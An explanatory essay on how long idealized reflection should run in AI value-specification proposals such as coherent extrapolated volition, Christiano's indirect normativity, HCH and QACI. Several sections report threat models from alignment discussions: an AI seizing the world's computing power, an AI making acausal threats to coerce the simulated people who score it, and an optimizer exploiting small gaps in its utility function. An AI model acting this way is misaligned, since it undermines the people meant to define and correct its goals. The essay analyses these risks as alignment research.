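# How long should idealized reflection run? Time and compute budgets as stopping rules

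## What a reflection budget limits

Idealized reflection is the thinking a person would do with more facts, more time and a clearer head. Some philosophers use its outcome to define what is good for that person. Some AI researchers have proposed it as the goal of a very powerful AI, because they think that what people ask for today is a poor guide to what they would endorse after thinking it through. The best-known such proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that the AI should begin by working out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". It should act only where those improved wishes agree, and people's own wishes about how to extrapolate should shape the method.

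In Yudkowsky's starting example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. "Knew more" covers this kind of gap between decision and volition. The example doesn't raise the question of how long reflection should run, since Fred needs only one fact.

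"Thought faster," by contrast, covers improvements that come from more time to think. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but who, given an extra week to think, would see and prefer a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. He also extends the phrase, arbitrarily by his own account, to thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons behind the same mental processes.

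"Grown up farther together" adds other people to the extrapolation. Yudkowsky writes that an extrapolation should not produce the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell, because people predictably affect one another, and some of what makes them kinder comes from that contact. Growing up also takes years, and nobody can hurry it by supplying the right fact.

The formula gives no duration, only comparatives (more, faster, farther) that need no end point. The rest of the document hints at different answers. When a correspondent asked how anyone could extrapolate a mind, Yudkowsky described the ideal as giving a person new knowledge, having them sit and think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. Those figures read as illustrations, and he defends neither. Elsewhere he wants the extrapolation to run until people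 recoil from some practice they now find normal, as later generations recoiled from slavery, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen. In a third place he has the AI adjust how far to extrapolate. It should go far enough for people's wishes to cohere, try another order of evaluation if that fails, and give up if that fails too. One could also read the formula's last clauses as leaving the length to the people themselves, but someone would still have to decide how long they get to consider that question.

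A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, describes people who could think as fast as the AI and "consider all the arguments". If the arguments ever ran out, this condition would make a set duration unnecessary. The same page rejects simply predicting what civilization will think in a thousand years, because the AI's own actions would affect the result, and because if the AI did nothing, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains. This objection seems right, and it applies to any number of years. Setting a length of time doesn't ensure that people's views change through learning rather than damage, so a budget can only be one part of the specification.

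### The terms

Idealization means replacing a person's actual attitudes with those they would have under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or more thought. The motive for it predates worries about AI. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Even philosophers who hold that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her tend to concede that her actual attitudes can fail to reflect it. Extrapolated volition is what a person, or humanity, would want after a specified idealization, and most of the difficulty is in specifying that idealization.

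A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting their particular judgments and general principles in light of each other until they fit together. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this procedure for rules of logic in a 1955 passage reproduced in Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*. He wrote that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Moral philosophers do the same with principles and cases. Someone whose principle condemns an act that seems plainly fine can change the principle or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* puts it, "bite the bullet" and change the judgment.

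A stopping rule is the condition that ends a process of reflection and fixes which of its states counts as the answer. Equilibrium can serve as a stopping rule because, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best equilibrium consists of judgments, principles and theories that we are no longer inclined to revise, so a person who has reached it has no reason of her own to go on. A reflection budget instead ends reflection after a set amount of some resource, whatever state the person has reached. It may cut her off in the middle of an argument or keep her reflecting long after she has stopped changing her mind. Other rules depend on the person as she is now. For instance, one could stop before the extrapolated wish gets too hard to explain to her. This difficulty is roughly what Yudkowsky means by the wish's "distance".

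Two more terms describe ways of avoiding a fixed budget. On the limit view, the answer is whatever reflection settles on if it never has to stop. An anytime process always has a usable answer, which is expected to improve with more time, so interrupting the process lowers the expected quality of the answer but still leaves one to use.

Let V(b) be the answer that a given process returns for a given starting person under budget b. Budget sensitivity is how much V(b) changes when b changes. Measuring it requires keeping the process and the person fixed. If Fred would reach one set of values after a year of thinking in a library and another after ten years in a monastery, the monastery may explain the difference better than the nine extra years do. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases in which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable or random, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana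 tomorrow. In those cases, V(b) is a range of answers with a probability on each.

The budget b limits the imagined reflection, for example to fifty years of growing up. It is separate from the resources of the machine that works out V(b). The machine has to estimate where those fifty years would lead, and it might do so in a second by rough modeling or in a month by detailed simulation. Yudkowsky has this arrangement in mind when he suggests that an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that, in a perfect one, between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. More computer time for the estimate would narrow that interval without changing the fifty years.

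### Five resources

A reflection budget most naturally limits subjective time, which is time as the reflecting mind experiences it, however fast that mind runs by an outside clock. It could also limit the number of steps of thought, the amount of computation, the number of copies of the reasoner, or amplification depth. Amplification depth is the number of levels of delegation allowed. At depth zero the reasoner works alone, at depth one she may pass sub-questions to copies or assistants, and each further level lets those helpers pass questions on in turn.

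Once minds can run on computers, two reflection processes can take the same calendar time and total subjective time, and use about the same computation, but differ in how long any one mind can think. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than an ordinary human one lives through 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, and near the end it can still be working on a problem it took up subjective centuries earlier. A thousand copies running at ordinary speed for a year also live through 1,000 subjective years in total, but no copy can have a thought that takes longer than a year. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his similar distinction between a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster and so finds the outside world very slow, and a collective one.

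Adding levels of delegation gives each reasoner an even smaller share of the work. Suppose each reasoner has one day to think and can delegate ten sub-questions, down to a depth of three. There is then one reasoner at the top, with 10, 100 and 1,000 at the levels below, or 1,111 in all, and together they think for about three years. Suppose also that each reasoner above the bottom level spends half a day dividing up her question, waits while the others work, and spends another half day combining their answers, while those at the bottom work for a full day. The whole exercise then takes four calendar days.

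| Arrangement | Calendar time | Longest time lived by one mind | Total subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind, ordinary speed | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| One mind, 1,000 times faster | 1 year | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 copies, ordinary speed | 1 year | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| Depth three, ten sub-questions each | 4 days | 1 day | about 3 years |

Steps and computation need separate treatment because minds can differ in size. Suppose Fred's bigger successor uses ten times as much computation for each step of thought. A budget in steps then gives both minds the same number of steps, while a budget in computation gives the bigger one a tenth as many. Which of them gets further is an open question, since the bigger mind may see in one step what the smaller one needs twenty to work out. A budget in steps also requires someone to define a step. Elapsed time is easier to agree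 on, but it is a poor measure of how much thinking got done, since a person can spend a week on a problem and think about it for only an afternoon.

"A thousand years of reflection" is ambiguous as a budget. It could mean one person reflecting for a thousand years or a committee of a thousand people reflecting for one year, and the two might well reach different conclusions.

### One question, two arguments

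An invented example shows how an answer can depend on b. A woman has to decide whether to accept option A, which is a drug that would permanently remove her capacity for grief. The argument in favor is quick to grasp: she would suffer less. The argument against is slower. It turns on how much of her attachment to living people depends on her being able to mourn them, and she has to work through many cases before she feels its force. Let the quick argument have a full weight of 1 and sink in over about 10 steps of thought, and let the slow one have a full weight of 1.5 and sink in over about 100. Her net support for the drug after n steps is then

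N(n) = (1 − e^(−n/10)) − 1.5(1 − e^(−n/100)).

The first bracket reaches 63% of its full value at 10 steps, and the second does so at 100. Her support is +0.49 after 10 steps, peaks at about +0.59 near step 21, and drops to +0.05 by step 100. It turns negative near step 110, reaches −0.50 by step 1,000, and barely changes after that.

Let V(n) be her verdict, which is for the drug if N(n) is positive and against it if N(n) is negative. She is for the drug at every budget from 1 to 109 steps and against it from 110 up, so one extra step changes her verdict only when it takes the budget from 109 to 110. Someone who tested whether the budget mattered by doubling it from 20 steps to 40, and then to 80, would get the same verdict each time and might reasonably conclude that the budget didn't matter.

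A rule that ended reflection once her opinion stopped moving would not be much safer. Her support stays between +0.56 and +0.60 from step 15 to step 30, so the rule could easily end reflection then, when the slow argument has had at most about a quarter of its full effect.

The kind of resource matters too. If 1,000 copies of her think separately for 50 steps each, every copy arrives at +0.40, and they vote unanimously for the drug after a total of 50,000 steps. One woman who thinks for 200 steps arrives at −0.30. The example assumes that copies cannot pass half-grasped arguments to one another, but whether they can is a large question in its own right.

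None of this is evidence that real reflection behaves this way. If the slow argument's weight is cut from 1.5 to 0.5, the sign never changes, and any budget gives the same verdict. If the weight stays at 1.5 but a third argument is added in favor of the drug, with a weight of 1 and a time scale of 1,000 steps, her verdict turns against the drug at around step 140 and back in favor at around step 690. In that version, a person who reasons for 500 steps ends up further from her final view than one who reasons for 50, contrary to the common assumption that more thought brings her closer to it.

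### Making the answer or finding it

What is wrong with stopping at step 100 in the original example, if anything is? The reply depends on what idealized reflection is for.

On the evidential reading, the result of idealized reflection is only good evidence of what is valuable. Whether the drug would be good for her doesn't depend on her reflection, and she reflects to get more evidence, as a doctor does by ordering a second test. On the constitutive reading, the result makes the thing valuable, and there is no independent fact for it to match. There is a similar division over reflective equilibrium, but it concerns justification rather than value. The Encyclopedia.com article notes that Goodman can be read as describing a useful method or as claiming that rules and judgments in equilibrium are justified by definition.

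Subjectivists, as Sobel describes them, think that attitudes ground truths about a person's good. If they let improved attitudes do the grounding, they are committed to the constitutive reading. Arbital comes close to this reading because it analyzes "What is right?" as a question about what an idealized version of the speaker would want. It adds that tampering with the speaker's brain is not supposed to change what is right, but its analysis still leaves no further fact that could make the idealized wishes mistaken.

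Yudkowsky's position in 2004 is harder to place. He says that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer", which sounds constitutive. About twenty pages later, he says that a coherent extrapolated volition has "no moral authority" and that he has no obligation to move his opinions toward it. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about his own ideal reply and the second is about a machine's output, which would be a rough estimate for a whole population and might not match any individual's best judgment. But he does not draw this distinction explicitly, so a reader could fairly find him undecided.

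The budget matters far more on the constitutive reading than on the evidential one. If the evidential reading is true and the slow argument against the drug is sound, the woman who stops at step 100 has made an ordinary mistake by not looking long enough. Because a margin of +0.05 is thin, she could guard against this by putting the decision off or asking someone who has thought about grief for longer. Choosing a budget then means weighing accuracy against time and compute. The choice can be serious, especially if an AI is going to do something irreversible with the answer, but a slightly wrong budget only makes the answer slightly less reliable as evidence.

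Suppose instead that V(100) makes things good for her. Then the drug is good for her, and what she would have seen at step 110 is not a correction, because the definition excludes anything after step 100. If the definition had used 200 steps, the drug would be bad for her, even with every other fact about her the same. She cannot discover by thinking further that 100 steps were too few, and no one can defend the number as accurate, because there is nothing for it to be accurate about. A defender of the constitutive reading could drop the number and adopt the limit view, or say that where reasonable budgets give different results, there is no fact about what is good for the person. The second option is a minor concession if such differences are rare and a major one if they are common.

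## The case for one long, fixed run

A defender of a fixed budget can make the number look much less arbitrary by choosing a very large one. If a person's views would settle long before a thousand years, it doesn't matter whether she gets nine hundred or eleven hundred.

The main proposal of this kind comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. His essay *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gives a precise form to an idea of Nick Bostrom's. Indirect normativity is the attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing the values down directly (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano claimed only that his version was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not think it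 solved the problem of controlling AI. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post that announced the essay, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise target lets critics state their objections concretely.

He delegated the philosophy because the people who build a powerful AI may be short of time. He thought that builders facing "the threat of catastrophe" should concentrate on survival and leave as much of the philosophical work as they could to "someone on a more relaxed schedule." That person is hypothetical, so the builders can give her as much time as they like. Bostrom (2014) studied second-best goals in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* for a similar reason. He thought the best candidates, such as coherent extrapolated volition, might be very difficult to implement.

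### From a brain to a number

The definition begins with a mathematical model of one particular person's brain. *Superintelligence 21*, a later part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, proposes obtaining this model without designing it by hand, by collecting high-resolution data about a real human and defining the virtual human as the simplest system that would match the data. The system has to be the simplest because many systems match any finite set of brain scans. One of them behaves like the person for the length of the recording and like a random number generator afterwards, but it is excluded because the extra rule for the switch makes it more complex than a plain model of the person.

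The model then gets an environment, which in the formal version is an idealized computer with no limit on speed or memory. Nobody could build such a computer, but it is easy to define. Christiano notes that the definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would be enough, as would a formal specification of Python running with unlimited memory. He expects the person would soon use it to create extremely pleasant surroundings for herself and a community to work with, made up of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. A run that lasts a hundred years for her could therefore contain far more than a hundred years of thought.

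With that help she works out what the AI should aim at. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the scheme, has her spend centuries on the nature of the good and then produce a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The AI adopts that function as its goal. Christiano himself thought the process would probably return a single number instead, which the AI would try to control.

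A single number can steer an AI if the people inside the run study what the AI does. Suppose they simulate its behavior in our world and would return 0.9 if it cured a disease and 0.1 if it took over the hospital. An AI that wants a high number and foresees their response will cure the disease, even if nobody gives it a list of good and bad outcomes. Christiano hoped that the people inside could use this method to control the AI's behavior in detail, and even encourage it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

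None of these steps contains a theory of how to extrapolate anyone's values, and *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects to the omission. It recommends idealizing the human decision procedure according to the procedure's own criteria and using the result as the AI's value system. It describes Christiano's scheme as outsourcing the work to a group of uploads (human minds running on computers). That description is fair, but whether it counts against the scheme depends on the budget. If the uploads had only a week, their creators might as well do the work themselves, but with centuries and an unlimited computer, the uploads could try the recommended research program and its rivals too.

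### Who ends the run

Christiano introduced the idea with an informal example in which the run lasts 100 years. In his summary of the formal proposal, though, the AI adopts "whatever values it eventually decides on," where "it" is the emulated human, so the run ends when that person decides. He also resisted a hard limit on the programs she starts along the way, because he ultimately wanted her to be able to run programs that need any amount of computation. That rules out stopping a program just because it has run for more than N steps, even though having the terminal kill any program that takes longer than, say, a million years would save her from many accidents.

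Read strictly, his proposal fixes the person and the environment but lets her decide how long to reflect. It would become a reflection budget if the AI had to take whatever draft she has at a set time. Another participant in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* suggested a similar proposal with a fixed length, in which an AI yields control to a program "as it would be after N cycles." The program starts with a team of uploaded researchers inside.

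The main reason to add a time limit is that she might never return anything. Christiano's essay warns that she could accidentally hang the terminal, "with catastrophic consequences," and that a complete safety net would run into problems of self-reference. The underlying difficulty is a standard result in computer science: no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. An automatic guard therefore has to cut off some programs that would have finished or let some run forever. One commenter proposed keeping the limit on steps but giving her computer an extra instruction that correctly determines, in a single step, whether any given program will finish. A definition can include such an instruction even though no real machine could have one, but the result would be harder for the AI to reason about.

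Christiano's summary leaves open what the AI should do if no answer ever comes back. An obvious patch is to set the number, U, to 0 in that case. Let p be the probability, in the AI's estimate, that nothing comes back. The expected value of U if the AI takes action a is then

E[U | a] = (1 − p) × E[U | a, and an answer comes back].

With p at 99%, the cure in the example above scores 0.009 and the takeover 0.001, so the AI still prefers the cure. As long as p is the same for every action, the risk of failure reduces all the scores in proportion and doesn't change their order. But if p reaches 100%, every action scores 0 and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. A time limit prevents this, provided she always has some draft on file, but the draft on file when time runs out may be one she would have thrown away a year later.

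### Defining a run without carrying it out

A definition can refer to a computation that nobody could ever perform. The article *unbounded analysis*, on solutions that assume unlimited computing power, uses chess as an example. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, described how to play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves. The tree is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too big for any real computer to search. The definition of a perfect move is still exact, and a decent player can rule out many moves without searching the tree.

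*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but complicated to compute exactly. One can take the comparison further. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln(x) of the whole numbers below a large x is prime, or about one in 8.8 × 10^29 here. The count is therefore easy to estimate to within a tiny percentage error, yet nobody knows whether it is odd or even. Christiano needs questions about U to be more like estimating the count than like determining whether it is odd or even. He wrote that the AI cannot work out U in full but could still have well-founded beliefs about it. For example, it could conclude that torturing humans would be bad according to U, by the same reasoning that leads us to that belief.

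This is why a very large budget is as easy to specify as a small one. The definition can say "a million years" instead of "a hundred years", and the AI only has to estimate where the extra years would lead, not run them.

In practice, an AI might still decide that the best way to learn about U is to carry out as much of the run as it can, and one commenter worried that it would consume the universe for computing power. Another replied that an AI clever enough to see that taking over our world serves its goal could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. He worried more that an AI starting with realistic computing power would accomplish nothing. The version with N cycles is riskier because the AI has to complete the simulation before anyone's values guide it, so each extra cycle prolongs the period in which it might wreck the outside world.

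### When a large number is good enough

Extra years of reflection are useful only if they lead to a stable result. In a later exchange about how to infer a committee's values, Christiano wrote that his approach lets deliberation continue "long enough that we expect it to have converged adequately." He presented it as an advantage that we only need to be able to predict what will happen as the agents reflect, without knowing how their minds are structured.

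If V(b) is the answer under budget b, convergence means that V(b) stays close to a final answer once b exceeds some length B. Any budget above B will do, so nobody has to know B exactly. Someone who is confident that B is below 10,000 years can set b at a million years and leave a 100-fold margin.

Convergence would also make the result easier for the AI to predict. It is easier to predict where a marble rolling around a bowl will be in an hour than in two seconds, because within an hour it will have settled at the bottom. If reflection works like this, an AI may be able to predict the result of a million years better than the result of fifty, which would make the huge budget an advantage.

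Without convergence, both benefits disappear. Suppose the society inside the run swings between two moral outlooks every 300 years, as each era reacts against the one before. After a million years it holds the second outlook, and 200 years later it swings back to the first. The choice between 1,000,000 and 1,000,200 years would then determine what the AI does with the world, and the run length would be as arbitrary as it was at a hundred years. Predicting the answer would require knowing the exact timing of more than three thousand swings.

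*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the scheme replaces the question of right and wrong with the question "how long do we run the simulation?" People have thought about the first question for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about the second. The objection is weaker if the simulated person's moral philosophy stabilizes in the long term, which the post grants may well happen, because a rough answer to the second question would then be enough. The post adds that stability might depend on other details, such as whether the environment includes periodic events that test the person under stress.

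The post also offers an argument for convergence. If there is a true utility function, it might stand out so clearly that almost any thinker would find it given enough time, just as travelers resting on smaller hills would notice a bright beacon on a high one. The post treats this as possible but too uncertain to stake the future of sentient life on. That seems reasonable, since the analogy assumes that a mind can see the beacon from wherever it stops.

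"Adequately" also needs a careful definition. An AI that optimizes hard for an approximation of the right function may end up far from where the right function would have led. Suppose V(b) and the final answer agree about 99% of the futures anyone would normally consider. A powerful optimizer looks for the future that scores highest under V(b), and that future may well be among the other 1%. A sensible test of adequate convergence would therefore compare what an AI would do under the two functions, since their overall resemblance is a poor guide to this.

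### Madness and drift

Thinking about one question for a hundred years could go badly. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* asked Christiano to imagine that someone kidnaps him, puts him in a box and tells him to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Giving him entertainment to prevent this could distract him or alter his values, and if the simulation instead stopped as soon as he answered, he might think mostly about his approaching death.

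Because of this last problem, a run of fixed length has an advantage over one that the person ends herself. If giving her answer ends her existence, she has a strong reason to put it off, but she gains nothing by delay if the run ends after a million years whatever she does.

Christiano replied that the box is the wrong picture, because the person in his scheme has unlimited computing power and can give herself comfort and company. This answers the objection about solitary confinement, but the commenter then raised two problems that unlimited computing power creates. Wireheading (direct stimulation of one's own sense of reward) would be easy, and it could start innocently with a simulated companion. Early choices about the environment could also shape all the later ones, making the run chaotic. Each run might then settle firmly, but on an answer that depends on small choices near the start.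 More years would not help, because they would not change those early choices.

Company is also hard to arrange. Another commenter thought it far too hard for the first person alone to create emulations of people who don't yet exist in the simulation, organize them into a productive society, and stop their values from drifting, all while keeping her own stable. She could simulate whole Earths to find colleagues, but some would be hellish, and a decent person would refuse to create them. Starting with a team, as in the version with N cycles, would ease the first problem but require modeling several brains instead of one.

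Christiano himself pointed out another source of drift. Anyone who found herself with infinitely powerful computers would realize that she was in a hypothetical, and he expected that in her place he would change his views about how much people in hypotheticals matter. This change is hard to classify as either an error or a discovery, but it follows directly from the setup, and no choice of b removes it.

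Small risks add up over a long run. Suppose that each year brings a 0.1% chance of some lasting corruption of her values that nobody inside notices. Her chance of remaining uncorrupted is then 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years, and less than 0.01% after ten thousand. A run like this eventually converges on corrupted values, so stability alone doesn't prove that the run went well. But if the society inside learns to protect itself and halves the annual risk every century, her chance of never being corrupted is about 82%, and most of the danger falls in the first few hundred years. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Christiano's reply about comfort and company works only if safeguards improve fast enough to keep the total risk low as the years accumulate.

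Errors in the model of her brain could have a similar effect. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer from it may be partly why people sympathize with others. Each decision about what to include in the model is also a decision about what matters in ethical thought, and according to the post, the conclusions would probably depend heavily on these decisions after hundreds of subjective years.

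Christiano has argued elsewhere that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify. If a slightly wrong model quickly makes bad predictions, observations of the real person will soon rule it out. That is a good reply for errors that show up within days. But an error that shifts someone's values slightly each decade would pass any test against a few weeks of recordings, and such errors matter most in a very long run.

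### Influence from outside

The AI might also affect the answer. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal on decision theory, worried that the AI could use "acausal control", or influence without causal contact, to make the hypothetical person return something easy to maximize. The AI can't send a message into a run that never happens. But if the people inside predict its behavior and respond to their prediction, its choice of how to behave determines what they respond to. It might adopt a policy of ruining our world unless they return a high number, and they might foresee this and give in. On further thought, Wei Dai considered this a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole, whatever kind of object the person returns.

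Another participant replied that the program should take no input and return its result blindly. The people inside would have no more reason to run this AI than any other dangerous one, so the threat becomes an ordinary safety problem they would have to solve anyway. This reply works if they return a complete utility function and never look at the AI. It fits less well with Christiano's single number, because he wanted the people inside to be able to watch the AI's reasoning when deciding how to reward it.

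Another suggestion was to let the AI influence the score it receives but not the researchers who define how to calculate it. Those researchers might relax the separation once they understood enough theory to do so safely. A long budget helps because they could spend the first thousand years without modeling the AI at all. This is no guarantee, since the AI could adopt its threatening policy in anticipation of the later years.

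Blindness does not address selfishness. If people's real values have a large selfish component, the simulated people may eventually realize this and have the AI serve them instead of the biological humans outside. More reflection would make the problem worse by making them surer of what they want. The commenter who raised this problem thought it affected coherent extrapolated volition too.

### A computation too remote to learn about

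All of this assumes that the AI can form sensible beliefs about U. One critic tested this assumption with a thought experiment in which the AI gets only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover them. The definition of U now includes a first step that recovers the scans by brute force. It still picks out the same U, and torture is still bad according to U. But the AI can no longer work this out from the definition, so it is unsafe to assume that the AI can do all the reasoning that we can.

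Christiano answered that the AI could borrow the models that humans already use to predict one another, or simply ask people. The critic replied that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow those models, and that it was unclear what the AI could ask when nobody knows how to formalize a word like "torture." The reply is strongest against an AI that starts with little computing power and no knowledge of people. An AI that had learned from a large body of human writing would already have much of the model it needs. But that model would be of people over ordinary lifetimes, while the definition concerns someone after centuries of thought with an unlimited computer.

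A later correspondent objected that even if an AI could reason about U in principle, the run adds an enormous fixed amount of computation to evaluating it. The correspondent added that the simulation has no known structure that would let an efficient algorithm predict the result. Christiano agreed that no known technique could implement a goal defined so abstractly. By then he was skeptical of the whole approach and thought it should be "at best plan B," to be used if nothing with more direct feedback worked.

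A longer run makes it harder to give the AI feedback. If the definition referred to one day of thought, people could sometimes carry out the day and compare the result with the AI's prediction. Nobody can check a prediction about a million years of thought, so an AI that is confidently wrong about the result will never receive a correction. Christiano's later day-by-day version doesn't require the AI to predict the whole run at once.

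## The case for many short runs joined together

The strongest argument for building a long reflection out of short ones is that we know how people behave when they think for an hour or a day. They get tired or bored, and sometimes they change their minds, but they very rarely come out with different basic values. We have no such evidence about a person who thinks for a thousand years. Joining short runs together adds more thinking by using many people, or the same person many times, while keeping each run to a length we understand.

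Short runs can still add up to a lot of thinking time. The earlier tree, with ten sub-questions each and three levels of helpers, contains 1,111 people. If each of them has one hour, they think for a total of 1,111 hours, or about 46 full days. A chain of 1,000 one-day intervals gives 1,000 days of thought, and each person in it lives through only one of them. These people are connected only by what they write down, and critics of short runs worry that the writing will convey too little or pass on something harmful.

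A budget of this kind has two numbers, the length of each run and the number of runs (or, in a tree, the number of levels). Each needs its own justification, because a thousand one-hour runs and forty one-day runs take about the same total time but might well give different answers.

### Humans consulting HCH

The best-known tree of short runs is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so Hugh can in effect consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best way then available to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had many problems.

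Suppose Hugh has to prove a mathematical conjecture. He can't prove it directly, but he sees that it would follow from three smaller results, so he sends each of them to a copy of himself. One copy finds that his result would follow from three still smaller ones, and sends those out in turn. Eventually some copy gets a problem he can solve on the spot, and the copies pass the proofs back up to Hugh. A reader of Christiano's post offered this example to show how the recursion can end. But if every Hugh passes on his question unchanged, it never ends, and the result is an infinite tower of Hughs who do no work. To prevent this, each Hugh must ask only for results smaller than the one he was asked for, and it helps if copies can report that they got nowhere. The tree also wastes work, because copies on different branches don't talk to each other and may prove the same result thousands of times.

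Without a limit on depth, the definition may not pick out a single answer. It requires a machine that answers as Hugh would if he could consult that machine, and several machines might meet this condition. Another reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to the next person. A machine that always returned it would fit the definition. Christiano agreed that if chains of questions never end, there is a whole class of solutions, and someone has to rule out the bad ones.

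A fixed amplification depth solves the uniqueness problem. At depth zero, Hugh's dispositions settle the answer. At depth one, he consults only copies whose answers are already settled, and the same reasoning works at every finite depth. This is an advantage of having a budget, although the unique answer can still be bad.

HCH is therefore a family of schemes that vary by person, thinking time and depth. Each person's clock has to stop while their helpers work, because otherwise Hugh would spend most of his hour waiting. Whether an hour is ever enough depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can break hard thinking into small pieces that others can do without understanding the whole.

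One reader asked Christiano for the hardest problem that a ten-level tree of people could solve if each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 people, who would think for about three million years in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers (references to material instead of the material itself). He admitted that it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent in calculus.

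This is a serious difficulty, though a defender can say that nobody in the tree has to understand general relativity as a physicist does, as long as each person gets a small step right. This defense works better for physics than for values, because if the question is what Hugh would want after much more thought, the Hugh at the top is supposed to see why the answer is right, and he has one day to do so.

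### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Since nobody can recruit a billion copies of Hugh, iterated amplification trains a model to answer roughly as the tree would. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tests a version in which a person, H, receives a question and thinks of a useful sub-question, which the current model, X, answers. After a fixed number of sub-questions, H gives a final answer. A second model learns to imitate H's part, so that H doesn't have to do it every time. The imitator and X then answer many more questions together, and X trains on the results.

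X begins by answering at random, so H is effectively working alone. X soon learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. The standard for a good answer comes from how H combines the sub-answers, not from any outside measure, and combining them usually takes value judgments as well as facts.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). If training came in separate rounds and the imitation were perfect, the model would match the depth-zero tree after one round, the depth-one tree after two, and so on, so the number of rounds would serve as the depth budget.

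Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model sees a rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64 and must work out where a given number ends up after up to 64 applications. Others include finding the distance between two points in a network and evaluating one variable in a long series of assignments. A hand-written program replaced H. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It learned to break up the questions from tens of thousands of examples, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether humans can break up interesting real-world tasks.

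The method probably worked so well on the rearrangement task because the task splits into smaller ones with short answers. To apply the rule 64 times, one can find where the number is after 32 applications, then find where that result goes after 32 more. Halving the problem six times reduces it to looking up a single entry. At each handover the helper can report everything relevant in one number between 1 and 64, whereas few conclusions about how to live can be reported so briefly.

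Training also weakens the argument that short runs are safe, because the finished model doesn't keep the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect it generally to work by some procedure of its own, which may treat a problem as a whole. The limit of one hour's thought per person applies to the process the model imitates, but may not apply to anything inside the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a scheme that adds intermittent oversight, in which Amp(M) checks M whenever the training target changes. This may catch a model that has departed from the tree, but not mistakes that the tree itself would make.

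### The same morning, many times over

A chain lacks the breadth of a tree, but it lets one line of thought continue. In question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, each link is a hypothetical rerun of the same period of one real person's life. Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023).

In the part that actually happens, a file appears on a computer at a certain moment, and some time later the person saves an answer with a cryptographic signature that distinguishes it from anything else. The definition then locates the first file within a mathematical description of our universe, replaces it with a text of the same length, and specifies the signed answer the person would have given to that text instead. This can be repeated any number of times with different texts, and each time the person starts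 from the same moment with no memory of the other runs.

She builds the chain of runs herself, because the definition evaluates her answer as a mathematical expression, and that expression can call the whole procedure again. In effect she can write, "Ask me again, but give me these notes." In the next run she reads the notes, improves them and passes them on. She can also start several runs at once, which turns the chain into a tree. When she is ready in one of these runs, she returns a rule that scores the actions the AI could take, and the AI looks for the action with the best score.

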